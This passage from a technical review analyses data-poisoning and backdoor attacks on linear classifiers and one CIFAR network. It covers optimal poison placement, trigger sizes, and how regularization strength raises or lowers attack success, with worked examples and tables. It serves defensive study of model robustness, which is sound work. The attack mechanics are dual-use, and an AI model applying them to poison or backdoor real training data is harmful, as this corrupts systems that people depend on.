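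Suya and colleagues derived these quantities from a case they could solve exactly. The data have one feature, normally distributed with the same variance in each class. The SVM is unregularized and learns only a threshold and which side of it to label positive. The attacker may place points anywhere between $-u$ and $u$.

The best attack puts all its poison at the two ends of this range, with the wrong labels. If the poison is strong enough, the SVM reverses its predictions, and the error becomes one minus the clean error. This reversal is easier with a larger $u$ and harder when the classes are well separated. Without a reversal, the poison only shifts the threshold. With class means four standard deviations apart, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the error from 2.3% to 3.7%. With means two standard deviations apart, the same shift raises it from 15.9% to 18.8%.

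For other distributions there is only an upper limit on the error. For the hinge loss it is

$$\text{error} \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{Size}),$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean model's average loss and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. The limit is loose. If the class averages lie at scores of $+1$ and $-1$, the second term alone is 28% for MNIST 6–9, where the observed error under attack is 3%. For Enron it is about 600%, which limits nothing.

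Regularization affects both terms, because shortening the weight vector reduces Size but raises the clean loss. Shortening alone would shrink Sep, SD and Size by the same factor and leave the ratios in the table unchanged, so a penalty can improve these ratios only by changing the vector's direction.

The ratios match the broad pattern in the table, but Suya and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. In a preliminary test on MNIST 1–7, they changed one factor gradually while holding the other fixed, and vulnerability also changed gradually. The Adult dataset fits the pattern only if the ratios exclude test points that the clean model already misclassifies.

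The normal distribution is also a poor model of the Enron data. With a Sep/SD of 1.18, normally distributed scores would give an error of about 28%, but the clean SVM has an error of 2.9%. Filtering the data raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD almost unchanged. With the filter, the attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, so limiting the points the attacker could use helped only a little while the classes stayed poorly separated relative to their spread.

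#### Conclusions drawn from MNIST

The choice of digits matters even within MNIST, where the increase for 4–9 is nearly three times that for 1–7. Demontis and colleagues used 8 and 9, a pair that Suya and colleagues did not include, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used 0 and 8. A flat error curve on an easy pair can be due as much to the data as to the victim's regularization penalty.

The size of the training set also matters. Biggio and colleagues' single poison point did more damage to SVMs trained on only 100 digit examples than 3% poison did here. Suya and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using heavily reduced versions of MNIST 1–7. The table therefore doesn't show that MNIST digits are robust in general.

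One of their theorems suggests why. It bounds the difference between the best attack on a finite sample and the best attack on the underlying distribution, and the bound shrinks as the sample grows or as the training objective curves more sharply. An L2 penalty adds curvature. Properties of the distribution are therefore least informative about weakly regularized victims trained on few examples, such as the 500 images used in the 2019 experiments.

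The large benefit of regularization in those experiments may not carry over to a bigger training set. On MNIST 1–7 with 3% poison, these attacks did only 2.4 points of damage, so a stronger penalty has little to remove. The damage on Enron is far greater, but a low $C$ did not prevent it for the SVM that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked. Comparing penalties within one dataset is informative, but the amount of damage a penalty prevents on one dataset does not predict how much it will prevent on another.

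### Backdoors in linear models

A backdoor should not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so studies usually measure its success by the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. In the studies below, the attacker chooses the trigger without using the victim's gradient, so every victim can train on the same poison, as in one row of a transfer matrix. The studies' results on regularization seem at first to disagree.

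#### Learning a trigger gradually

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested the four learners of the 2019 study with many penalties. They gave the loss on the backdoor examples a weight $\beta$ in training:

$$\min_w \; L(D_{\text{tr}}, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, the poison goes from having no effect on training to counting as much as any other data. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against $\beta$. A steep fall near $\beta = 0$ means the model learns the trigger easily. The slope at that point contains the inverse Hessian, as the poisoning gradient does, so a penalty that adds curvature to the training objective tends to flatten the learning curve there.

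The tasks used pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small set of ImageNet photographs), with 1,500 training images each. On MNIST, the trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the lower right corner. For the photographs, the classifiers used features from a trained neural network. In most tests, 10% of the training data contained a trigger.

Strongly regularized models learned the trigger slowly, while weakly regularized ones could learn it quickly even from a small amount of poison. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images while the backdoor mostly failed, but there were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible. In the linear classifiers, learning the backdoor increased the norm of the weight vector, and on MNIST the new weight appeared where the trigger was. A squared penalty on the weights discourages this growth.

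According to one sentence in the paper, the favourable settings for linear classifiers have weak regularization. This contradicts the learning curves and the advice to regularize as strongly as possible while losing only a little accuracy. Inconsistent notation may be the cause. In a test of which training images most influenced a prediction, Cinà and colleagues give their low-complexity SVMs the smaller $\lambda$, which would make sense if $\lambda$ meant $C$ there.

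#### A ridge example with a trigger

A variant of the two-feature ridge example, again the author's own, has such favourable settings. It has 100 clean points with $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the second feature is like a corner pixel that is always dark. The attacker adds ten points from the negative class with $x_2 = t$ and the label $+1$. The backdoor works if a new negative point with $x_2 = t$ gets a positive score. For a ridge penalty $\alpha$, that happens when

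$$1000\,t^2 + \alpha\,(10\,t^2 - 90) > 0.$$

| Trigger size $t$ | Penalties at which the backdoor fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\alpha$ of 12.5 or more |
| 2 | $\alpha$ of 80 or more |
| 3 or more | none |

The model classifies every clean point correctly at any finite penalty, so a defender facing a small trigger can choose a large $\alpha$ without losing accuracy on clean points. A larger trigger adds more variation along its own direction, so the penalty shrinks the weight in that direction less and gives less protection. The protection disappeared in the same way when the attacker repeated an availability poison many times.

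#### Why stronger regularization can help the attacker

Granziol and Flynn (2025) reach a different result for ridge regression in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*. They assume random, independent features and clean labels unrelated to those features. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $a$ to a fraction $\theta$ of the examples and changes their labels from $-1$ to $+1$. When the dataset is large, the score of a new triggered input is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Poison efficacy is the probability that this score is positive, $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Without poison, it is 50%.

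Poisoning does not always become steadily more or less effective as the penalty increases. Granziol and Flynn found that its efficacy tends to rise with stronger regularization at 1% poison and a ratio of features to examples of about 0.013, similar to that of MNIST.

An approximate calculation by the author shows how this can happen. When there are few features per example, the mean score is about $a^2\theta/(1 + a^2\theta + \lambda)$. Most of the spread comes from weights that the model has fitted to noise, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(1+\lambda)$. For $a = 5$:

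| Penalty $\lambda$ | Mean score | Standard deviation | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.121 | 95.1% |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.061 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 97.6% |

The penalty cuts the trigger's effect on the score by a factor of nine, but it cuts the noise by slightly more. The published formula gives a mean twice as large as the one used here, and using it would raise every efficacy without reversing the trend.

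The disagreement with Cinà and colleagues therefore comes largely from the different settings. On MNIST, the trigger has to overcome a real signal that survives strong regularization, and the trigger lies in pixels that hardly vary in clean images. In the random model, only noise opposes the trigger, and the penalty removes that noise. The data also vary most along the trigger's direction, because clean data vary equally in all directions and the poison adds variation along that one. Most useful classifiers rely on a real signal, so the experiments of Cinà and colleagues are the better guide to them. Even so, a smaller effect on the score does not necessarily mean fewer successful triggers.

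#### The cost in accuracy

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses kernel ridge regression with $m$ nearly identical poison points. If the influence of the clean data near the trigger is negligible, the poison changes the score of a triggered input by

$$\Delta f = k_0\, y_t\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + k_\zeta m}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the attacker's label, $k_0$ is the similarity between the triggered input and the poison, and $k_\zeta$ is the poison's similarity to itself. With both similarities equal to 1, $n = 1{,}000$ and ten poison points, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the change from 0.50 to 0.09. With 100 poison points, the same increase lowers it only from 0.91 to 0.50. The mean score in the random model also falls as the penalty rises. The formula leaves out the clean score that the trigger must overcome, so it does not give a success rate.

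Granziol's regularization experiments instead penalize the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In the analysis, this is equivalent to a larger ridge penalty for a linear kernel. For nonlinear kernels it mainly suppresses functions that change quickly, and it always makes the model fit its training data less closely.

The downside was measured on a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR images with random crops and flips, not on a linear classifier. The results at 2% poison follow.

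| Strength of gradient penalty | Accuracy / attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy / attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% / 82.1% | 84.2% / 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% / 72.0% | 82.3% / 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly disabled the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about six points compared with the weakest. Training for longer recovered four of those points, but the attack success rate rose to 71%. The middle penalty had given almost the same accuracy and attack success rate after 90 epochs. A penalty that stops a backdoor under one training schedule may therefore fail under a longer one.
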